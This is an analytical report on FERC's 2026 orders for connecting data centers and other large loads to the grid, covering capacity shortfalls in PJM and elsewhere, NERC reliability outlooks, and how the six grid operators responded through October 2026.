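The orders may still favor gas in practice. The proposed faster study for plants that match a nearby data center's hourly demand is open to any technology, but a gas plant can follow that demand through the night, while a solar or wind farm would need a lot of storage to do the same. States that want to limit new gas plants will have to use their own permits and planning rules.

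### The third of the country outside the six regions

The former FERC commissioner Allison Clements criticized FERC for leaving out regions without a grid operator, where she said about a third of the population lives. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors competitive markets, said these areas "typically suffer from the worst transmission and interconnection practices", according to Construction Dive. Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies agreed that FERC should act there.

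The missing federal rule would do little to protect most households in these areas. One utility typically supplies nearly everyone, so costs shift mainly between its own retail customers, and only the state can prevent that. Local cooperatives and city-owned utilities are more exposed because many buy transmission from a large neighboring utility at rates that FERC regulates, and those rates can rise when the neighboring utility builds lines for a data center. A cost recovery agreement would protect them just as it would protect Buckeye Power in Ohio.

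FERC had answered this criticism in advance by encouraging utilities outside the six regions to file their own proposals and keeping Wright's rulemaking docket open. The approach could also spread without an order to the Pacific Northwest, where the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs most of the region's high-voltage grid, is already reforming how customers get access to its lines. Bonneville may borrow from the six cases, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*.

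However, encouragement is a weak way to increase transparency, because the least transparent utilities have the least reason to change voluntarily. FERC has also set no date for returning to the subject. Texas, which is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, is making its own rules. Linklaters reports that Texas regulators approved a temporary process for studying some requests of 75 MW or more in batches on the same day as the June orders.

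### The case for restraint

Many of the lawyers and former officials who commented thought FERC was right to limit the authority it claimed. Mark Christie, a Republican who chaired FERC until 2025, had warned that federal control of data center connections could raise retail bills and harm reliability, the Washington Examiner reported. He praised FERC for issuing separate orders instead of adopting what he called Wright's "very flawed regulation". Matthew Christiansen of the law firm Wilson Sonsini told Bloomberg Law that he saw nothing in the proposals that intruded on state authority.

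Some of the support came from groups that usually disagree about power markets. Power for Tomorrow, which defends state-regulated utilities, argued that the six markets were too different for a single case and combining them "would obscure more than it reveals". Hartman, who favors competition, also thought regional investigations should work better than a uniform rule. Consumer Energy Alliance's *CEA Commends FERC for Taking Action on Large Load Interconnections* also praised FERC for avoiding a one-size-fits-all approach. The alliance says it speaks for families and businesses, but its members include energy companies, so its praise is weak evidence of what households think.

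FERC's restraint also saves time. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, estimated that FERC would have needed two to five years to draft and finish a national rule, and a lawsuit by the states could have further delayed any protection for customers. Kershaw told Construction Dive that FERC has more jurisdiction than it claimed but can act faster and more durably when it keeps the legal risk low.

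Her colleague Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, thought FERC had gone to the limit of its jurisdiction, according to Tamborrino and Kirkland. He advised states to quickly write rules that accommodate large loads and protect other retail customers, because FERC could otherwise claim broader authority over connections. Many states had started well before the June orders, with 77 tariffs in force or pending by March. Costs from a neighboring utility or state are a harder problem for them, and they still need FERC to address it.

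## The objection that faster connection adds no power

Within days of the June orders, several news sites questioned whether there would be power to send through new lines, an assumption in the debate over who pays for them. Even if a developer gets a quick study, signs a fair agreement and pays its share of the upgrades, its data center will add demand to a region that may not have enough power plants.

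### From The Next Web to Begeek

TechCrunch and The Next Web raised the objection on 18 June, the day FERC issued the orders. The Next Web wrote that FERC had dealt with how data centers connect but not with where their electricity would come from. *L’IA bouscule un réseau électrique déjà dépassé* (2026), published on 22 June by the French technology site Begeek, argued that the fast lane fixes paperwork and procedure but not the lack of generating capacity, so it only speeds up entry to a highway that is already full.

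Apart from the highway, little in Begeek's article is original. It has the same figures as The Next Web for the queue of power plants, wholesale prices and the offshore wind leases that the Trump administration paid to cancel. It also repeats The Next Web's mistake about the 30-day reports. The 60-day deadline was for defending connection rules, according to FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* (2026), but both articles say it was for defending electricity prices (Begeek's word, "tarifs", normally means prices in French).

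Where the two articles differ, Begeek's is less precise. The Next Web named one utility, American Electric Power, that had discussed leaving PJM, while Begeek wrote that large utilities were threatening to leave. Begeek also wrote that FERC had listed no alternative transmission technologies, although the PJM order names several. Its article is therefore not independent evidence of a shortage.

Both sites were writing about power plants. Transmission advocates had complained months earlier that the country has too few high-voltage lines. The two claims need separate evidence, because a region can have enough plants but lack the lines to carry their power to a data center.

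### The articles' figures, checked and updated

The Next Web wrote that by the end of 2023, the power plants waiting to connect had more capacity than all existing plants combined. That is still true, although the queue shrank by 21 percent over the next two years. At the end of 2025 it held 2,061 GW of proposed plants and storage, compared with 1,374 GW in operation, according to ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it was down to 1,919 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which uses a slightly different count.

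Most projects in the queue never open, so a long queue doesn't mean that plenty of power is on the way. Of the projects that entered between 2000 and 2020, only 19 percent, with 13 percent of the capacity, were operating by the end of 2025. If 13 percent of the capacity in the June 2026 queue reached operation, it would add about 250 GW. Planners could count on less than that at peak times, since solar and wind farms often produce well below their maximum and batteries run down. Projects also take longer than they used to. The median plant completed in 2025 had entered the queue 5.1 years earlier, compared with 3.2 years for plants completed in 2015.

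The Next Web reported that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day in two years. These prices come from auctions in which PJM pays power plants and other suppliers to be available in a future year. Both figures are correct, but about 80 percent of the increase came in a single auction, whose results PJM (2024) announced in July 2024. The higher figure was also out of date, because PJM had held another auction in December 2025. PJM (2026) published the latest results on 14 July.

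| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Supply against PJM's reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | Met |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 in most of PJM | Met |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | Met, with no excess |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 6,517 MW short |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 6,831 MW short |

The price has been at a FERC-approved cap for three auctions in a row, so it no longer shows how scarce capacity is, and the small drop in the last row does not mean that supply is recovering. Without the cap, the July auction would have cleared at $554.72, and at $776.69 in the Chicago region, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Household bills have risen far less steeply than these prices because capacity is only one part of wholesale costs, which are only one part of a bill.

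The articles' other price figure, a rise of up to 267 percent in wholesale electricity rates over five years, comes from Bloomberg. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia, Gilchrist and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, applies it to areas surrounding data centers. The figure is a local maximum that readers could easily mistake for a national trend. It also doesn't show how much of the increase data centers caused, since fuel prices and the weather affect wholesale rates too.

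### How short of power plants is the grid?

The broadest evidence comes from NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), which covers the US, Canada and a small part of Mexico. NERC found that 13 of 23 areas face challenges in securing enough supply over the next ten years, including five of the six regions in the June orders (all but California). NERC expected summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over the decade, mostly because of data centers. A year earlier it had expected 132 GW. Plants with more than 105 GW of capacity may also retire.

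The near term looks better. Larson (2026) reported in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC rated no region as high risk for summer 2026, although analysts called this a reprieve rather than a fix. In November, NERC found that supply had also improved for the coming winter. Parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short if extreme weather coincides with bottlenecks on power lines or gas pipelines, Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*.

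PJM has the best-documented shortage. In the July auction, it fell 6,831 MW short of the supply it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows one shortage event in ten years. PJM stressed that the shortfall does not necessarily mean blackouts. It would still have a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, but would run the system with more risk.

The amount of new supply is more worrying. Only 525 MW in the auction came from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, while the peak demand forecast rose by about 2,000 MW. The total PJM bought rose by 3,733 MW, but PJM attributed the largest gain, in gas capacity, mainly to a higher reliability rating for existing plants, coal units that had switched to gas, and plants that had sat out the previous auction. PJM can't count on repeating those gains every year.

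Other regions are in less trouble than PJM. New York expects a deficit of about 225 MW in 2033, growing to 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). MISO's outlook has improved because forecast plant additions are outpacing demand growth, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. Begeek's image of a full highway therefore fits PJM but is exaggerated for the country as a whole.

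Some analysts think even NERC's forecast is too gloomy. In *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, written for four environmental groups, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) point out that NERC counts a future power plant only once it has a signed connection agreement, but counts data centers at an earlier stage. NERC also leaves out imports that aren't under firm contract, even though regions have relied on them in emergencies. The utility forecasts NERC used imply about 90 GW of growth in US data center demand by 2030, while the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that chip supply would limit that growth to 65 GW.

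After combining all their corrections, the three analysts found that every region could meet its summer peak in 2030. The criticism of NERC's uneven counting is convincing, and NERC acknowledged that PJM and Texas had since found some large projects slowing down or failing to appear. But the optimistic result requires several things to go right at once, and Brooks and colleagues call delays in connecting power plants the most significant risk. PJM's July auction, four months after their review, still fell short. That shortfall also depends on a demand forecast, so it would shrink if data centers arrive late.

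### How short is it of transmission?

Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which campaigns for new transmission, responded to Energy Secretary Chris Wright's proposal in November 2025. Its director, Christina Hayes, said, "You simply cannot interconnect 21st-century loads to a 20th-century grid." The group wanted FERC to quickly implement Order No. 1920, its 2024 rule on long-term regional planning. It also warned against making each newcomer pay 100 percent of upgrade costs, which it said would recreate the bottlenecks that have held up power plants for more than a decade. FERC's June orders leave most upgrade costs in shared rates, which is closer to the group's position than Wright's plan was, but FERC did not order any new regional lines.

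NERC's figures largely support the complaint. NERC reported 41,000 miles of high-voltage line in development for the next ten years, up from about 28,000 a year earlier, but nearly all the increase was in lines not yet under construction. At least 390 of the nearly 900 projects were behind their original schedule, and siting and permitting were among the most common causes.

Only about 4 percent of those projects connect neighboring systems, but such lines can be very valuable in an emergency. Power transfers between regions helped grid operators avoid planned blackouts during the bitter cold of early 2026, according to *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026). During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to SPP. When a region is short of power for a few days, a line to a neighbor with spare power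 serves the same purpose as a local power plant.

A lack of transmission is also one reason for the shortage of plants. When the grid near a proposed plant is full, the developer often has to pay for upgrades. In a study SPP released in March 2026, the median cost was $375 per kilowatt, ACORE reports. For a 200 MW solar farm, that would add $75 million to a construction cost of roughly $320 million. Many developers withdraw when they face these costs. Projects that withdrew faced a median upgrade cost of $235 per kilowatt, compared with $34 for those that went ahead. ACORE's members want cheaper connections, but its figures come mostly from grid operators' studies and academic research.

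It also cites researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who wrote in June 2026 that the process for connecting generators may be the main bottleneck for large loads in some places. If they are right, studying the data center itself more quickly won't help much there.

### What 5 GW of data centers would require

In a simplified example of how faster connection affects the need for power plants, a region's demand peaks at 100 GW. Planners require a reserve of 15 percent above that peak, and the region has exactly the 115 GW of capacity it needs. Developers then connect data centers that can draw 5 GW.

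| Data centers' use in the tightest hours | New peak | Capacity needed | New capacity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 5 GW | 105 GW | 120.75 GW | 5.75 GW |
| Half, 2.5 GW | 102.5 GW | 117.875 GW | 2.875 GW |
| None | 100 GW | 115 GW | None |

In the first row, the region needs more than 5 GW because the reserve grows with the peak. The calculation assumes the following:

- Capacity means the output planners can rely on when supply is tight, so 5.75 GW of solar panels would not be enough.
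- The reserve requirement stays at 15 percent. PJM's target for 2026/27 was 19.1 percent, which would raise the first figure to almost 6 GW.
- No plants retire, and the region neither imports nor exports power.
- The lines can carry power from any plant to any data center.
- The data centers cut their use in every tight hour, for as long as necessary, and planners trust them enough to leave that demand out of the peak.

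The case in the last row removes only the need for extra capacity. The data centers would still use more than 40 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and existing plants would have to run more often and burn more fuel to supply it. That could raise wholesale prices even if the region never ran short.

Flexibility also would not fix an existing shortage, such as PJM's. If the region had started with 110 GW, it would be 5 GW short before the first data center arrived, and still 5 GW short if every data center cut its demand to zero on request.

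Faster connection doesn't change any number in the table, but it means the extra capacity is needed sooner. If new procedures let the data centers start in 2028 instead of 2030, the region must have that capacity two years earlier. This does no harm in a region with spare plants, but in PJM it could make the shortage worse before new plants can open. It is unclear whether connection will actually speed up. By the end of November, developers were not getting the faster federal process they had hoped for, according to Allsup's *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (2026).

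### What FERC can do about supply

FERC's defenders can correctly reply that it has no authority to order anyone to build a power plant. Congress left decisions about generation largely to the states, and in competitive markets companies build a plant only if they expect it to be profitable. This is a good answer to anyone who blames FERC for failing to build, but it does not reduce the shortage.

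FERC also has more influence than this reply suggests, because it approves the market rules that determine what a plant can earn. One such rule is PJM's price cap, which PJM designed with the governors of its 13 states to protect consumers. But PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges that such a cap can reduce investment in supply. At the uncapped price, the capacity PJM bought in July would have been worth about $28 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

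A higher price would not have solved the problem that day. Suppliers offered only about 1,300 MW more than PJM bought, far less than the shortfall. Any benefit would have come years later, if investors had believed that high prices would last. In the meantime, customers would have paid more, including to the owners of existing plants.

Another reply is that FERC did address supply in the June orders. It required each grid operator to report within 30 days on how it would secure enough generation for large loads, and it proposed faster studies for power plants that serve a nearby data center. Majkut and colleagues count capacity shortfalls and weak transmission among the issues operators must address. But the reports themselves add no power, and the operators' replies in July mostly described measures already under way.

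The proposal on nearby plants could do more, because it rewards data centers that bring their own supply. The research firm Halcyon has identified 28 GW of gas plants under development to power data centers directly, though many may never open. In the example above, data centers that brought 3 GW of new, reliable capacity would cut what the rest of the region must find from 5.75 GW to 2.75 GW, while a contract with an existing plant would leave it at 5.75 GW.

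### Using capacity that sits idle

The best argument against the objection is that the grid has plenty of unused capacity for most of the year. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so on an ordinary day many plants run at low output or not at all. A data center that can cut its power use on the few days when demand peaks could use those plants without requiring new ones.

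In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible load the grid could add. They added a constant new load to past hourly demand in each of 22 areas, which together account for about 95 percent of US peak demand. They assumed the new customers would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise have exceeded the area's previous peak. The grid could take 76 GW of new load if these customers gave up an average of 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use. At 1 percent, it could take 126 GW.

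A quarter of a percent of a data center's annual electricity use equals about 22 hours at full power. The cuts would affect more hours than that, because in most of them the data center would only have to reduce its use partly.

The estimate is a useful upper limit, but it assumes that power can reach every point in each area, so it can't show whether a particular substation has room. Some plants that look idle in spring or fall are closed for maintenance, and past peaks become a less reliable guide as old plants retire. Norris and colleagues presented the result as a first estimate and did not claim that flexibility could replace new plants and lines.

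The other doubt is whether data centers will use less power when asked. Utilities doubt that bill credits are enough to persuade them, and because the new services in FERC's orders are voluntary, grid planners can count only on the customers who sign up.

Texas lawmakers gave the state's grid operator more power to force new large loads off the grid in an emergency. According to Brooks and colleagues, the operator assumes in its forecast that this will reduce the growth in peak demand by 84 percent. Texas has yet to test that assumption in a severe shortage.

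Elsewhere, grid operators have a cruder version of the same tool. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that if supplies run out this winter, they can ask the Energy Department for emergency authority to make data centers switch to backup generators. NERC regards this as a last resort. It might prevent a blackout, but planners can't treat it as a substitute for power plants in an ordinary year.

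### Fast tracks for new power plants

FERC has also approved several measures outside the June orders to connect power plants sooner. The newest is PJM's expedited interconnection track, which FERC approved on 9 June, nine days before it issued the orders. To qualify, a project must have at least 250 MW of capacity, have a pledge of support from the state's siting authority, and aim to start operating within three years. PJM expects to consider up to ten requests a year, with a connection agreement about ten months after each application, according to Enerdata's *US FERC approves fast-track plan for grid interconnection until 2027* (2026). The track opened on 31 July 2026 and runs through 2027.

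Ten plants of the minimum size would provide 2,500 MW, a little over a third of July's shortfall. The deadline may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the program, because PJM said in May that a new gas turbine plant needs at least four years even under optimistic assumptions. A gas project could qualify only if its developer had already done much of the preparation, including ordering the turbines.

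In an earlier program, PJM selected 51 projects with 11.8 GW of capacity for faster study in 2025. Ten of them, with almost 4 GW, have since dropped out, mainly because of high connection costs, which exceeded $1 billion for some projects. PJM had moved these plants up the queue but had not added transmission for them to connect to.

MISO's larger program has completed or is evaluating applications from 61 projects with about 32 GW of capacity, after another 8 GW withdrew. NERC wrote in January that completing these plants on time would eliminate MISO's reserve shortfall. SPP is studying another 13 GW in a similar program. These programs are the most substantial answer to Begeek's objection because they address the capacity it says FERC neglected. But the plants still have to open on time, and about 70 percent of MISO's fast-track capacity is from gas plants, which can run short of fuel in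 extreme cold.

ACORE argues that the fast tracks favor gas over wind, solar and batteries, which developers can build in about two years. The group has an obvious interest in saying so. But the argument has some force for a shortage that starts in 2027, because most new gas plants would start running too late to help.

PJM has also proposed making an emergency purchase of new capacity and connecting data centers on the condition that they cut their power use when necessary. Congress has been working on supply too, and by November 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to speed up energy infrastructure, according to *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026).

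### The cancelled wind leases

The Next Web and Begeek also cited the Trump administration's agreement to pay the energy company Invenergy $765 million to cancel four offshore wind leases near California, Maine and New York. The Next Web put the total spent on ending offshore wind projects at about $2.6 billion. It wrote that the agreement came on the same day as FERC's orders, and took the timing as a sign that the government was speeding up demand while paying to remove supply. Begeek dated the announcement to Wednesday, which would be the day before the orders.

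The criticism of federal energy policy is fair, but it doesn't apply to FERC, which had no part in the payments. Each lease only gave Invenergy the right to develop a site, and building anything there would have taken years. The largest project could have produced up to 2.4 GW, enough for about 1.8 million homes, but only in strong wind, so planners would have credited it with much less.

Cancelling the leases therefore does not affect PJM's 2028 shortage. It could matter more in New York, where the grid operator expects a deficit starting in 2033 and a wind farm might have been ready by then. Invenergy said it would put the money into gas plants in the Midwest and geothermal projects in the West. Those could eventually produce as much reliable power as the wind farms, or more, but none of it would be in New York or New England.

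## The grid operators' first replies, July and August 2026

In late June, ISO New England (ISO-NE) announced in *ISO-NE provides update on compliance with FERC large loads order* that it and its region's transmission owners "intend to fully comply". It also explained then how FERC might give it until 16 November. The other five grid operators do not appear to have published comparable statements that month.

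All six grid operators filed their reports on generation on 20 July, as FERC had ordered. Within two weeks, most had asked for more time on everything else.

The reports were meant to show how each operator would secure enough generation for large loads, but FERC required little more than a list of proposals and dates. An operator could comply by listing its committee meetings, and PJM's report was close to such a list.

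### PJM and New York

PJM had the most to explain because its July auction had fallen 6,831 MW short. Its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) mainly describes work in progress. That spring, PJM, its market monitor and member groups had put forward 24 proposals, 13 for an emergency purchase of capacity and 11 on service to large loads while supply is short. Members held advisory votes on 30 June, and PJM's board was still deliberating when PJM submitted the report.

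PJM expected to file a plan for the emergency purchase around 31 July and one for service during shortages around 7 August. Under the second plan, all large loads could connect, but those that hadn't brought enough supply might have to cut their use before other customers did. PJM's board chose a version of that plan on 31 July, according to a letter from PJM (2026). A separate proposal to FERC followed in August.

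PJM was also considering three ways to change how its market pays for supply, with a filing planned for 2027:

- Keep the capacity market, but cover most demand through long-term commitments.
- Let areas within PJM choose different levels of reliability, so that an area could accept a higher risk of shortages.
- Rely less on the capacity market, and let power plants earn more from selling energy and grid services.

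None of these would add supply soon. PJM was reviewing 829 applications from proposed power plants, totaling about 212,000 MW, according to *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026), a comparison written for New England's market participants. At the national average for older projects, 13 percent of that capacity would reach operation, adding about 28,000 MW. That is less than the 30,000 MW of data center growth PJM has forecast between 2024 and 2030. The completion rate may be higher now that developers must show their projects are ready, but PJM gave no estimate of its own. The National Law Review later put the shortfall that the emergency purchase is meant to address at about 60,000 MW, almost nine times the gap in the July auction.

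NYISO has more time because it expects no statewide deficit until 2033, though New York City may have local needs as early as 2031. Demand could grow faster than planned. The queue of large loads had reached 51 projects and 12,670 MW by May 2026, according to the Regional Plan Association, though much of that is uncertain. NYISO also counted 89 supply projects, totaling more than 11 GW, that had finished the connection process but were not yet operating.

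NYISO was considering a faster study for plants needed to keep the grid reliable, and simpler rules for owners who modernize existing plants. It might also make large loads responsible for a supply shortage they help cause. That would go well beyond FERC's June proposals on cost, which cover transmission and certain grid services but not generation shortages. NYISO planned to finish these planning proposals by the end of 2026 and file them around March 2027. It was preparing its reply to the rest of the June order on a separate schedule.

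### SPP and MISO

SPP argued that its existing rules dealt with the problem, according to the legal blog Climate Solutions Law (2026). In summer 2026 the eastern part of its system had a reserve margin of 17.1 percent, about 5,750 MW more than it needed. All 65 utilities and other suppliers required to secure capacity had done so.

SPP could also point to services that FERC had already approved, including the 90-day study of a load together with its generation and the interruptible service that took effect on 1 July. Another process, in force since 2025, lets SPP study a new load using power plants that are only planned. Until the load has firm service, the transmission customer pays for 100 percent of the network upgrades. This payment rule is closer to what Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted than anything FERC proposed in June.

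SPP was still adding to this list. It planned to file a proposal by 16 November for a service for large loads that adjust their use to the price of power. It had also asked FERC to let it check after each season whether suppliers had enough capacity for the actual peak, adjusted for the weather, and charge those that fell short. These could include utilities that underestimated their data centers' demand. SPP's evidence of a surplus covers only one summer, however, and developers of the new plants in its fast-track program would not start signing connection agreements until September.

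MISO reported that it had enough capacity for the next five years, based on a survey it published with its states in June. Utilities in the region expected demand to grow by 3.1 to 5.1 percent a year, or about 16 to 28 percent over the five years. By July, MISO had completed fast-track studies of 40 power plants totaling 19 GW.

MISO also named two new measures with early filing dates. The first, due around 31 July, was a connection agreement for power plants that serve only a load at the same substation and send no power into the wider grid. Engineers would need to study little beyond the substation, so the plant could connect sooner and would probably need fewer upgrades. But its spare output could not help the rest of the region during a shortage.

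The second measure, which MISO planned to file around the end of September, was a parallel study of a large load and the generation meant to serve it. MISO would use the same assumptions for both and finish in about 120 days, longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a load. Only loads of 250 MW or more would qualify, five times FERC's suggested threshold. The generation's capacity could be up to 150 percent of what the load needs, so a 400 MW data center could bring up to 600 MW.

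### California and New England

CAISO gave the clearest forecast. Its *Informational Report* (2026) cites state planners, who expect data center demand on CAISO's grid to rise by 1.8 GW by 2030 and by 4.9 GW by 2040. The 2030 increase is about 6 percent of the growth PJM expects by then. CAISO's wholesale costs fell by 6 percent in 2025, and in 2026 it had more than 2.5 GW of capacity beyond what it needed to meet its reliability target.

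CAISO credited this to how it and the state divide the work. California's energy commission forecasts demand, its utility commission orders suppliers to buy capacity, and CAISO plans the transmission lines. In February 2026 the utility commission ordered another 6 GW by 2032, partly because of data centers. Suppliers already had more than 20 GW under contract to meet requirements through 2029.

California's comfortable position depends on continued construction. The state projects that it will need more than 74 GW of additional installed capacity by 2035 to serve all kinds of new demand, replace old plants and meet state policy goals. That is roughly 7 GW a year, so California would have to keep up its 2024 and 2025 pace for about a decade.

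CAISO proposed no new generation requirement for large loads. It planned to address the rest of the June order through public consultations, with a first proposal on 12 August, a revised proposal on 21 September, a board vote on 28 October and a filing on 16 November.

Electricity demand in New England has been flat or falling for a decade, and ISO New England expects only a small amount of growth from data centers and other large loads over the next one, according to its *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). Yet it proposed the strictest rule of the six grid operators. Its *Informational Report* (2026) says that new large loads should have to bring their own new generation and that its capacity market should stop counting them.

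Normally the capacity market buys enough capacity to cover forecast demand. If a 500 MW data center entered the forecast, the market would buy more, and other customers could face higher prices. Under ISO-NE's plan, the market would buy no capacity for the data center, and the data center's supplier would have to arrange new generation instead. Until that generation and any grid upgrades were ready, the data center could take only interruptible service modeled on SPP's.

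ISO-NE still had to work out how to match a data center's use with the output of its power plant, so that if the plant broke down during a cold spell, other customers would still have enough power. It planned to file detailed rules in 2027. Data center developers had opposed a similar idea in PJM in 2025 because it singled them out. They may object in New England too, but they have less at stake there because they have few projects.

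### Did the reports answer the question?

| Operator | Supply outlook | Main measures named | Expected filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Demand growing faster than supply | Emergency purchase, and cuts for large loads without enough supply | 31 July and 7 August 2026 |
| NYISO | Statewide deficit from 2033 | Faster studies for needed plants, possible responsibility for large loads | March 2027 |
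| SPP | Surplus in summer 2026 | Existing services, plus one for loads that respond to prices | By 16 November 2026 |
| MISO | Enough for five years | Agreement for plants that send no power to the wider grid, and parallel studies | 31 July and end of September 2026 |
| CAISO | Surplus in 2026 | Existing state planning and procurement | No new generation filing |
| ISO-NE | Healthy reserves, few large loads | Large loads bring their own new generation | Detailed rules in 2027 |

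CAISO answered FERC's question most fully, because it gave a forecast for data centers and showed where the supply would come from. SPP and MISO answered it for the near term. ISO-NE said large loads should solve the problem themselves, a clear policy but one that does not guarantee anyone will build the plants. NYISO acknowledged a future deficit but did not settle on a remedy.

PJM mainly listed work under way, but its plans for an emergency purchase and for service during shortages were more urgent than anything the other operators were preparing. PJM also wrote that new demand was outpacing new capacity. Runge and Czepiel therefore overstated its confidence when they concluded that all six operators considered their existing markets and planning adequate in the near term. Climate Solutions Law read PJM's report as an admission that supply was already insufficient at times.

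### Ninety more days

PJM and a large group of its transmission owners asked FERC on 28 July to pause their case for 90 days. NYISO and ISO-NE, each with its transmission owners, followed on 3 August, the last day for such requests. CAISO also filed a request, according to slides from CAISO (2026), and MISO had said in July that it would file one.

PJM argued that the June order overlapped with its co-location case and that it needed to consider both together. It planned three meetings with members before an advisory vote on 28 October. Its transmission owners pointed out that they alone have the right to file regional transmission rates, so PJM could not write the cost recovery agreements without them.

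In New York, the utilities wanted time to coordinate with state regulators on preventing cost shifting. NYISO said ready-made solutions are harder to adopt because its system for reserving transmission differs significantly from FERC's standard model. The state's reliability council, NYSRC (2026), supported a delay so that NYISO could prepare a well-supported proposal.

NYISO staff had already shown members a detailed outline on 23 July. *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order* (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026) proposed a 90-day screening of each large load and a 90-day study of its effect on the grid. If one follows the other, they would take 180 days, twice FERC's suggested maximum. Loads that would cause problems could still connect on interruptible service if NYISO could control their power use. They could bid no more than $200 per megawatt-hour, so they would have to cut back when the price rose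 above that.

Nobody appears to have objected to the requests from PJM and New York. An industrial customers' group, the power producer Constellation and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association supported PJM's request. No one replied to New York's, but FERC had allowed only three days for answers, so the lack of replies is weak evidence of agreement.

On 14 August, one business day before the replies were due, FERC (2026) gave PJM and its transmission owners the full 90-day extension, and it did the same for New York. Both deadlines moved from 17 August to 16 November. Utility Dive reported that FERC had extended the grid operators' deadlines generally. Answers to the replies in the PJM and New York cases are due on 16 December, a day later than RMI stated.

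FERC was fairly lenient. It had said in June that each request must include a "reasoned and specific explanation" of when a filing would come. In its New York ruling, FERC said the applicants had met that condition, but acknowledged in a footnote that the transmission owners gave no date for any separate filing. FERC relied on NYISO's date instead.

An operator that filed its own tariff changes by 16 November would not have to answer the June order, but the case against its old tariff would stay open until FERC decided otherwise. FERC encouraged operators that wanted their cases closed to explain which of their changes resolved which of its findings.

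Because of the extension, the June warnings about the 60-day deadline were never properly tested. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute had predicted cursory replies, and the National Law Review had noted that operators' consultations on tariff changes can take several months or longer. The requests for delay support both points, since the operators that applied did not think they could write adequate proposals by August. Few of the July reports contained finished proposals. FERC had anticipated this by offering the pause in its original orders. With the pause, operators had about five months, and they filed their proposals in mid-November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

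### How ready were the operators' rules?

In July, Majkut and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the six operators' existing policies with FERC's five categories of reform. On what they called a conservative reading, they judged the policies plausibly sufficient in only six of the 30 cases. They did not expect any operator to pass in all five categories.

SPP was furthest ahead, with dedicated studies for large loads, a similar process for the power plants that serve them, and an interruptible service already in effect. PJM had begun work on co-location and limited transmission services. MISO and CAISO had incomplete or inconsistent procedures for studying plants near a large load, while ISO-NE and NYISO had none that met FERC's criteria.

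The grid operators were weakest on protection against cost shifting. The analysts thought only SPP and PJM might meet FERC's standard. Including PJM seems generous, since FERC had preliminarily found PJM's protections inadequate a month earlier.

The comparison measures rules, so it can mislead readers about where a data center would find power. PJM scores better than CAISO in several categories, but PJM has a serious shortage of capacity while CAISO has a surplus. Of the six operators, only SPP had both a surplus in 2026 and most of the procedures FERC wanted.

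## FERC's rejection of most of PJM's plan, October 2026

In summer 2026 PJM sent FERC two plans for its capacity shortage. One was to buy new generation in an emergency auction. The other would let large loads connect without waiting for new supply, but PJM would cut their power first when the grid ran short. By 9 October FERC had suspended the auction and rejected most of the curtailment plan, mainly because it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers.

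### Who would have faced curtailment

PJM (2026) filed the curtailment plan on 13 August under section 205 and named the new arrangement Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS). PJM's earlier name, "connect and manage", describes the idea better.

PJM defined a large load as a customer with a peak of 50 MW or more at a single site. Affiliated facilities within a mile of each other counted as one site, so a developer could not avoid the rules by dividing a campus into 40 MW buildings. Only new large loads, those that started up after 1 June 2027, faced curtailment. If a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW after that date, the extra 30 MW would count as new, according to PJM's July design summary, *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). The plan exempted areas where utilities secure their own capacity outside PJM's auctions.

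The cutoff date would have limited the plan's early value. PJM's shortage also begins in June 2027. Data centers already running by then helped cause it, but they would have kept full service. In summer 2027, PJM could have cut power only to load connected since the start of June, probably a small part of that year's gap of more than 6,500 MW.

The filing had two other main parts. One was a registry of large loads, listing details such as their location, start date, expected demand and backup generation. Under the other, starting with the capacity auction for 2029/30, PJM would have stopped buying capacity for new large loads that had not brought their own, so that those loads would not raise the price for everyone else.

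### What counted as new capacity

A large load could avoid curtailment if its supplier brought enough new capacity to cover its peak demand. PJM called this Bring Your Own New Capacity (BYONC). A contract with a plant that the region already relied on would not do, and the July summary drew the line as follows:

| Counted as new | Did not count |
|---|---|
| Newly built power plants and storage | Capacity that had already sold in an earlier auction |
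| Extra output from upgrades to existing plants | A plant whose owner postponed its retirement |
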